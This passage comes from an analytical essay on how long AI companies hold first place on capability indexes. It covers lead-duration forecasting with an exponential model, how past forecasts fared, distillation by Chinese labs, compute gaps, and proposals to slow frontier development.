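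The comparison is only partly reassuring, because public lags have shrunk too. GPT-4's wait before release was about 60% as long as its 352-day public lead. Mythos's 114-day wait is nearly 80% as long as the 147 days Kimi K2.6 needed to match Claude Opus 4.5. If other recent models waited as long as Mythos, a larger share of each lead now passes before release, when the public can't see it.

Restrictions affect the scores too. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI, explains that outsiders could not test Mythos 5. With Fable 5, requests that triggered a safety filter got no answer through the API, so testers could either send them to the older Claude Opus 4.8 or count them as failures. DeepLearning.AI adds that Artificial Analysis used Opus 4.8 for about 8% of the tasks in its index. If Opus 4.8 solved a little over half of these, counting them all as failures would have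 lowered Fable 5's score by more than four points, enough to lose first place.

Even a public model can become unavailable after release. ProPakistani reported that Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a US government directive and was working to restore it. Epoch AI's count uses release dates, so Fable 5 kept its place in the count during the suspension. The best model available to customers during that time was probably GPT-5.5 Pro.

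## Forecasting how long the next lead will last

Judging by the leads since GPT-4, a company that takes first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has about an even chance of keeping it for 11 weeks and about a one-in-five chance of keeping it for half a year. These estimates are rough because they rest on only eight completed leads, which are also weak evidence about whether any company will lead for a whole year again.

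### The procedure

1. Define the lead. Say whose lead it is, over which rivals, on which test or index, and what counts as a match.
2. Choose past cases that fit the same definition, and choose them before working out the answer.
3. Estimate a distribution from those cases, so that the forecast gives the chance of each length instead of one number.
4. Adjust for what has changed since, and record each adjustment so that a reader who disagrees can undo it.
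5. State in advance which results would show that the forecast was wrong.

The first step matters most. Under the strictest matching rule, the lead OpenAI took with o1-preview had not ended by September 2026, so there are almost no completed leads to forecast from.

### A worked example

Here, a lead starts when a company's model takes first place on the ECI and ends when another company's model scores higher. By the central estimates of 1 September 2026, the eight leads that began and ended between February 2024 and June 2026 lasted 40, 72, 84, 194, 22, 216, 23 and 180 days, with a mean of 104 days and a median of 78.

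The simplest model assumes that leads end at a constant rate, so a leader is equally likely to lose first place on any given day, however long it has held it. If the average lead is $m$ days, the chance that a lead $L$ lasts longer than $t$ days is

$$\Pr(L > t) = e^{-t/m}$$

For a lead longer than GPT-4's 352 days, this gives $e^{-352/104}$, or about 3%.

That calculation treats the average of 104 days as known, although it comes from only eight leads. A standard correction averages the formula over all plausible values of $m$. With $n$ past leads that add up to $S$ days, it gives

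$$\Pr(L > t) = \left(\frac{S}{S+t}\right)^{n}$$

where $S$ is 831 and $n$ is 8. The table compares both versions with the leads themselves.

| The lead lasts more than | Past leads that did | Constant rate, average of 104 days | With the average uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 6 of 8 | 75% | 75% |
| 90 days | 3 of 8 | 42% | 44% |
| 183 days (half a year) | 2 of 8 | 17% | 20% |
| 352 days (GPT-4's lead) | 0 of 8 | 3% | 6% |

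The last column implies a median of 75 days and an 80% chance of a length between 11 and 277 days.

Which company is leading is only a weak basis for adjusting the forecast. OpenAI's four leads averaged 166 days and the four held by Anthropic and Google averaged 42, but four cases each is very little evidence, and a company's release schedule can change. A better reason to shorten the forecast is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all held or shared first place on another index within three months in autumn 2026. However, the five leads since o1-preview averaged 127 days, which is a reason to lengthen it. Neither reason is well enough supported to move the median far from 75 days.

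The forecast is so wide that it would take several leads to refute it, since one hardly could. If leads end at a constant rate and last 104 days on average, a quarter should last more than 144 days and a quarter less than 30. The chance that at least three of the next four leads last more than 144 days is about 5%, as is the chance that at least three last less than 30. Either result would be a good reason to abandon the constant-rate model.

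A forecast made in September 2024 would have done reasonably well. Four leads had ended by then, GPT-4's 352-day lead and the next three, and they averaged 137 days. OpenAI's new lead lasted 194 days, and the model would have given it a 24% chance of lasting at least that long. Claude Fable 5's lead is a rougher test because its only available end date comes from the Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI tied Anthropic on that index at most 92 days after Fable 5 came out, well inside the forecast range of 11 to 277 days.

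### Why the lead under way is usually a long one

Someone who asks about "the current lead" on a random day will usually find a longer one than the average of 104 days. The eight leads cover 831 days, and OpenAI's three longest account for 590 of them. A random day therefore has a 71% chance of falling within one of those three, even though they are only three of the eight leads. Each lead counts in proportion to its length, so the average length of the lead under way is

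$$\frac{\sum L_i^2}{\sum L_i} = \frac{131{,}545}{831} \approx 158 \text{ days}$$

OpenAI's lead lasted 161 days, using the later date that Epoch AI gives for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A random day falls, on average, halfway through the lead, so about 79 days remain. A company's current lead is therefore a poor guide to how long the next company will lead.

Adjusting this forecast for how long the current leader has already led can be misleading. By 1 September 2026, Anthropic had led for 84 days, and all three earlier leads that passed 84 days had lasted at least 180. That pattern suggested Anthropic would lead for another three months, but OpenAI drew level on the Artificial Analysis index about a week later.

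### What eight cases can show about a year-long lead

The estimated 3% chance of a lead longer than GPT-4's 352 days is very uncertain because it is based on only eight leads. A 90% confidence interval for the true average lead runs from 63 to 209 days. The chance of a lead longer than GPT-4's is 0.4% if the average is 63 days and 19% if it is 209 days.

The choice of cases also affects the estimate. The count starts just after GPT-4 lost first place, so it excludes the one lead that lasted a year, which makes such leads look rarer. Including GPT-4 as a ninth case raises the average to 131 days and roughly doubles the chance of another lead longer than 352 days, to 7%. If we assume no statistical model of how long leads last, the eight original leads, all shorter than a year, are compatible at the usual 95% level with up to 31% of leads lasting at least a year.

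Very long leads may also have a different cause from ordinary ones. Most of the eight leads began with a model that was a point or two ahead, while GPT-4 was at least 11 points ahead. The size of the jump is therefore worth checking as soon as a new leader appears. Epoch AI publishes a trend line for the best reasoning models, with a 90% range for the score of the next leader. On 3 December 2026, the line stood at 168.8 and the top of the range at 175.0. A model at the top of the range would be about five months ahead of the trend, which rises by 14 points a year. To lead by a year, a model would need to be more than twice as far above the trend, unless its rivals had fallen below it.

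### How published forecasts turned out

In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected the leading companies to keep their best ideas secret, their methods to diverge, and open-source developers to find it much harder to compete. OpenAI did keep o1's method secret, but DeepSeek passed o1-preview in 130 days and published its own. Aschenbrenner's forecast looks better over a longer period. Seven weeks after his essay, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was about level with the best closed model, and on the ECI no leading open-weight model has come that close since R1.

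*AI 2027* (April 2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Its competitors are three to nine months behind in late 2025, and the best Chinese developer is about six months behind in mid-2026. The Chinese figure was close to the actual gap on the ECI, where the best Chinese model was 159 days behind when it came out in May 2026 and Kimi K3 was 133 days behind in July.

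The figure for other competitors was still correct on 17 November 2025, when the best models from Google, Anthropic and xAI all scored below OpenAI's seven-month-old o3. The next day, Google released Gemini 3 Pro and took first place. A lag of seven months, though correctly measured, would have been useless for predicting when OpenAI's lead would end.

Sam Altman said in early 2025, soon after R1 came out, that OpenAI would keep less of a lead than in previous years. He was right compared with GPT-4's lead of 352 days, but OpenAI's next lead lasted 216 days, longer than the 194 it had with o1-mini and o1. A remark attributed to Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer at the time, put the lead at three to six months. That range is near the average for the four leads that began and ended after January 2025, but only one of them, at 180 days, falls within it. Two lasted about three weeks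 and the other about seven months.

Some forecasts about China have also been wrong. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a forum post, collects predictions from prominent people in the AI safety community and finds that they consistently underestimated Chinese developers. The author picked the predictions, so the post can't show how common the mistake was. Many people did underestimate DeepSeek before it released R1. But anyone who then expected DeepSeek to stay as close would have overestimated it, because its later models were between five and nine months behind at release.

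### The trend line that reached zero on 3 December 2026

In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) made the prediction in its title, partly as a joke. Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, measured how far the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The gap had been shrinking since about summer 2024, and a straight line through it, extended six months, reached zero on 3 December.

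Dborin doubted the line because he got a different result when he repeated the measurement on 18 benchmarks from the same company. The average gap was almost flat, at just under five months for the whole period. Most of the improvement came from coding, where open-weight models went from 15 months behind to one or two. On most of the other benchmarks, the gap grew moderately. The same models could therefore support a forecast of parity by Christmas or of no change, depending on which benchmarks were used.

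Raschka happened to measure the gap on that same day. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. A closed model had first reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. Raschka used the related Progress Index, so this isn't an exact test, but a three-month gap is clearly not zero, and it is shorter than the flat average of almost five months.

A straight line fits the gap badly because the gap drops with each strong release and then widens again. The date when the line reaches zero also depends heavily on which releases it goes through. On Raschka's figures, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot AI published its weights on 27 July, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November. A line through these two points reaches zero in May 2027. A line from R1, which was 130 days behind, to Kimi K3.1 Pro reaches zero in July 2028.

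### The case for short leads

A leader has to stay ahead of every rival at once. Suppose three rivals work independently, and each would take 312 days on average to overtake the leader, with the same chance of doing so at any time. Their rates add up, so the first of them overtakes the leader after an average of 104 days. A fourth equally good rival would cut the average lead to 78 days. Real rivals aren't independent, since they hire from each other and use many of the same ideas, but the example shows how leads can stay short even if every competitor is slow.

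Evans, in *How will OpenAI compete?*, counts about half a dozen organisations with competitive models that overtake one another every few weeks. He sees no known mechanism, such as the network effects that protect a social network, that would give one company a lead the others could never match. This is a strong argument against a permanent lead, but a weaker one against a lead of a year, which GPT-4 achieved without any such mechanism.

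New methods also tend to be easy to improve at first. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, says in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that a new technique often comes with an "overhang" of computing power, data and efficiency improvements that nobody has yet applied to it. OpenAI had worked on reasoning for years, but Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic adopted it within months. If the next advance is also a new technique, followers will have the same easy gains.

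Followers can also learn directly from the leader's model through distillation, in which a developer prompts one model and uses its answers to train another (Center for a New American Security [CNAS], 2026). The developer can target particular abilities by choosing what to ask and how often. Companies routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed.

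There is now much better evidence of distillation than when DeepSeek released R1. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told the US Senate that there was "strong evidence" of Chinese companies using it to extract capabilities from American models. *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, by Wildeford and Bearman, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all published evidence of such campaigns within a month. Anthropic attributed the campaigns against Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, which may help explain why the campaigns were hard to spot.

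These figures measure how much text the companies collected. It is much harder to estimate how many months that text saved them. The accusations come from competitors with an interest in stricter rules. Even so, distillation would help explain why Chinese models stay several months behind American ones without falling much further back. A follower can start copying a model only after gaining access to it, and then needs time to collect its answers and train on them. When the leader speeds up, the follower's training material improves too.

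### The case for longer leads

The strongest argument that leads will lengthen is based on the gap in computing power between companies. Ho (2026), in *Keeping up with the GPTs*, notes that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A company with less of it can't run as many experiments, train models as large or serve as many users. It has to compensate through efficiency, as DeepSeek did with R1, or by borrowing from the leader.

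AI-assisted research could make that difference matter more, because computing power can then do some of the researchers' work. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. Many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so he estimates that the American company would do research only about 1.9 times as fast. If that is right and nothing leaks, a year of the American company's research equals almost two years of the Chinese company's, and the lag should grow quickly.

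No such growth is visible yet, since Kimi K3's lag on the ECI was the shortest for an open-weight model in a year. AI assistance may have become strong enough to matter only recently. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, but the ECI data stop on 1 September. Leaks and distillation could also be cancelling the advantage.

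Limits on distillation would then lengthen the lag. Companies can close suspicious accounts, check who their customers are or show less of a model's reasoning. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, immature domestic chips and a crackdown on distillation. Nine months would be slightly longer than DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag in April and twice Kimi K3's, so the next few Chinese releases can test the forecast.

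Withholding a model is a more complete defence, since nobody can distil a model they can't use. It also makes public comparisons less informative. *The gap between US and Chinese models is < 2 months*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, starts from the two months between the releases of Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, which scored one point higher on the Artificial Analysis index. It then puts the true gap at about six months, solely because Anthropic already had Mythos internally in February. That is one person's estimate, and it assumes that Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, had no better unreleased model.

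Measurements on specialised tasks also suggest that the usual indexes understate the lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from October 2026 that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind. On a test of reading photos of half-built IKEA furniture, the lag was about seven months. Hardly anyone would train a model specifically for furniture assembly, so this result may reflect the lag in general ability better than a result on a famous coding test would.

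A lag that stays the same in months can still matter more as models improve. When Kimi K3 came out with scores similar to those of American models launched one to seven weeks earlier, scaling01 asked in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* why the gap mattered. The post notes that the length of software task a model can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model three months behind can handle tasks about 60% as long as the leader's. The difference is 24 minutes when the leader can complete one-hour tasks and grows to 16 hours when it can complete 40-hour tasks.

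Most of these arguments concern the lag between American and Chinese companies, or between closed and open-weight models. They apply much less to the gaps between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which all have enormous computing power, use their own models for research and can hold a model back. Most likely, then, first place will keep changing hands among these three every few months, while Chinese models fall further behind if the limits on chips and distillation hold. AI-assisted research could still let one of the three stay ahead for longer. If one got a model that was much better at research and kept it private, its lead could grow for months before anyone outside noticed.

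### If the leader slows down

In September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. A common objection is that China would catch up. This gave people a new reason to ask about lags, since the size of the American lead seems to show how long a slowdown could last.

In a LessWrong post of 1 December 2026, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue against that inference. In their view, what matters is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They divide the capabilities of Chinese models into a homegrown part, which comes from China's own chips, researchers and data, and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, purchased training environments and the use of American models for research.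 The homegrown part would keep growing during an American slowdown, but much of the other part depends on learning from new American models.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. If the follower is $G$ points behind and improves by $v_F$ points a year while the leader improves by $v_L$, the follower catches up after

$$T = \frac{G}{v_F - v_L} \text{ years}$$

Kimi K3 scored 5.2 points below Claude Fable 5. From R1 to Kimi K3, the best Chinese scores rose by about 12 points a year, compared with 14 for the best models overall. Nobody knows how much of the Chinese pace came from the United States, so the table covers two possibilities, that Chinese progress would continue unchanged or that it would halve.

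| What American companies do | Chinese progress stays at 12 points a year | Chinese progress falls to 6 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Stop completely | Gap closes in about 5 months | Gap closes in about 10 months |
| Slow to 7 points a year | Gap closes in about a year | Gap never closes |

The same 5.2-point gap could thus last five months or for ever, depending on two speeds that can't be inferred from a lag measured during a race. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it plausibly contributes a lot to Chinese models and is relatively easy to restrict. But Chinese labs' own work may contribute more than Americans assume. *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower* includes an account by an observer in China, who describes "quiet confidence" there that the country will not fall far behind, given its national plans for data centres and chips.

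Parrack thinks the United States has room for pacing, which means running research below its maximum speed while continuing to sell and use AI. His reason is that having about nine times as much AI computing power as China is a more durable advantage than a research lead of a few months. He estimates that a leading American company could match a Chinese rival's research speed with less than a third of its own computing power and use the rest for safety, security or customers. He adds that OpenAI has already lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, so a steadier pace might not set it back much.

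Parrack's argument depends on the computing advantage lasting. He considers the objections that China might pool its computing power when American companies can't, and that export controls might fail. The argument also depends on security, since he calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if another state can steal a model or the methods behind it overnight. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* makes a related case, describing a "fast follow" strategy in which China works to catch up on chips and expects to do best at applying AI, for instance in manufacturing. If that is China's plan, a few months' difference in model quality matters less to either country than talk of a race implies.

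Amodei (2026) makes the most concrete proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Among other rules for the leading companies, he suggests that they wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build its successor. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes this principle as a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement. Other research could continue during the wait, and Amodei opposes a general pause.

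A single wait would not end the lead over China, even if all American progress stopped during it. At 12 points a year, Chinese models would gain two points in 60 days and three in 90, reducing a 5.2-point gap to 3.2 or 2.2 points. Once racing resumed, the leader would regain only about two points a year, so a second 90-day wait or a third 60-day wait within the same year could end the lead. This is close to a worst case, because it assumes that a wait stops all American research and does not slow Chinese companies.

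A company that waited alone would run a much greater risk of losing first place to another American company. Three of the eight past leads ended within 60 days and five within 90, even though the leaders were racing the whole time. Amodei therefore has a good reason to want a law that binds every leading company, since a company that waited voluntarily could lose its whole lead.
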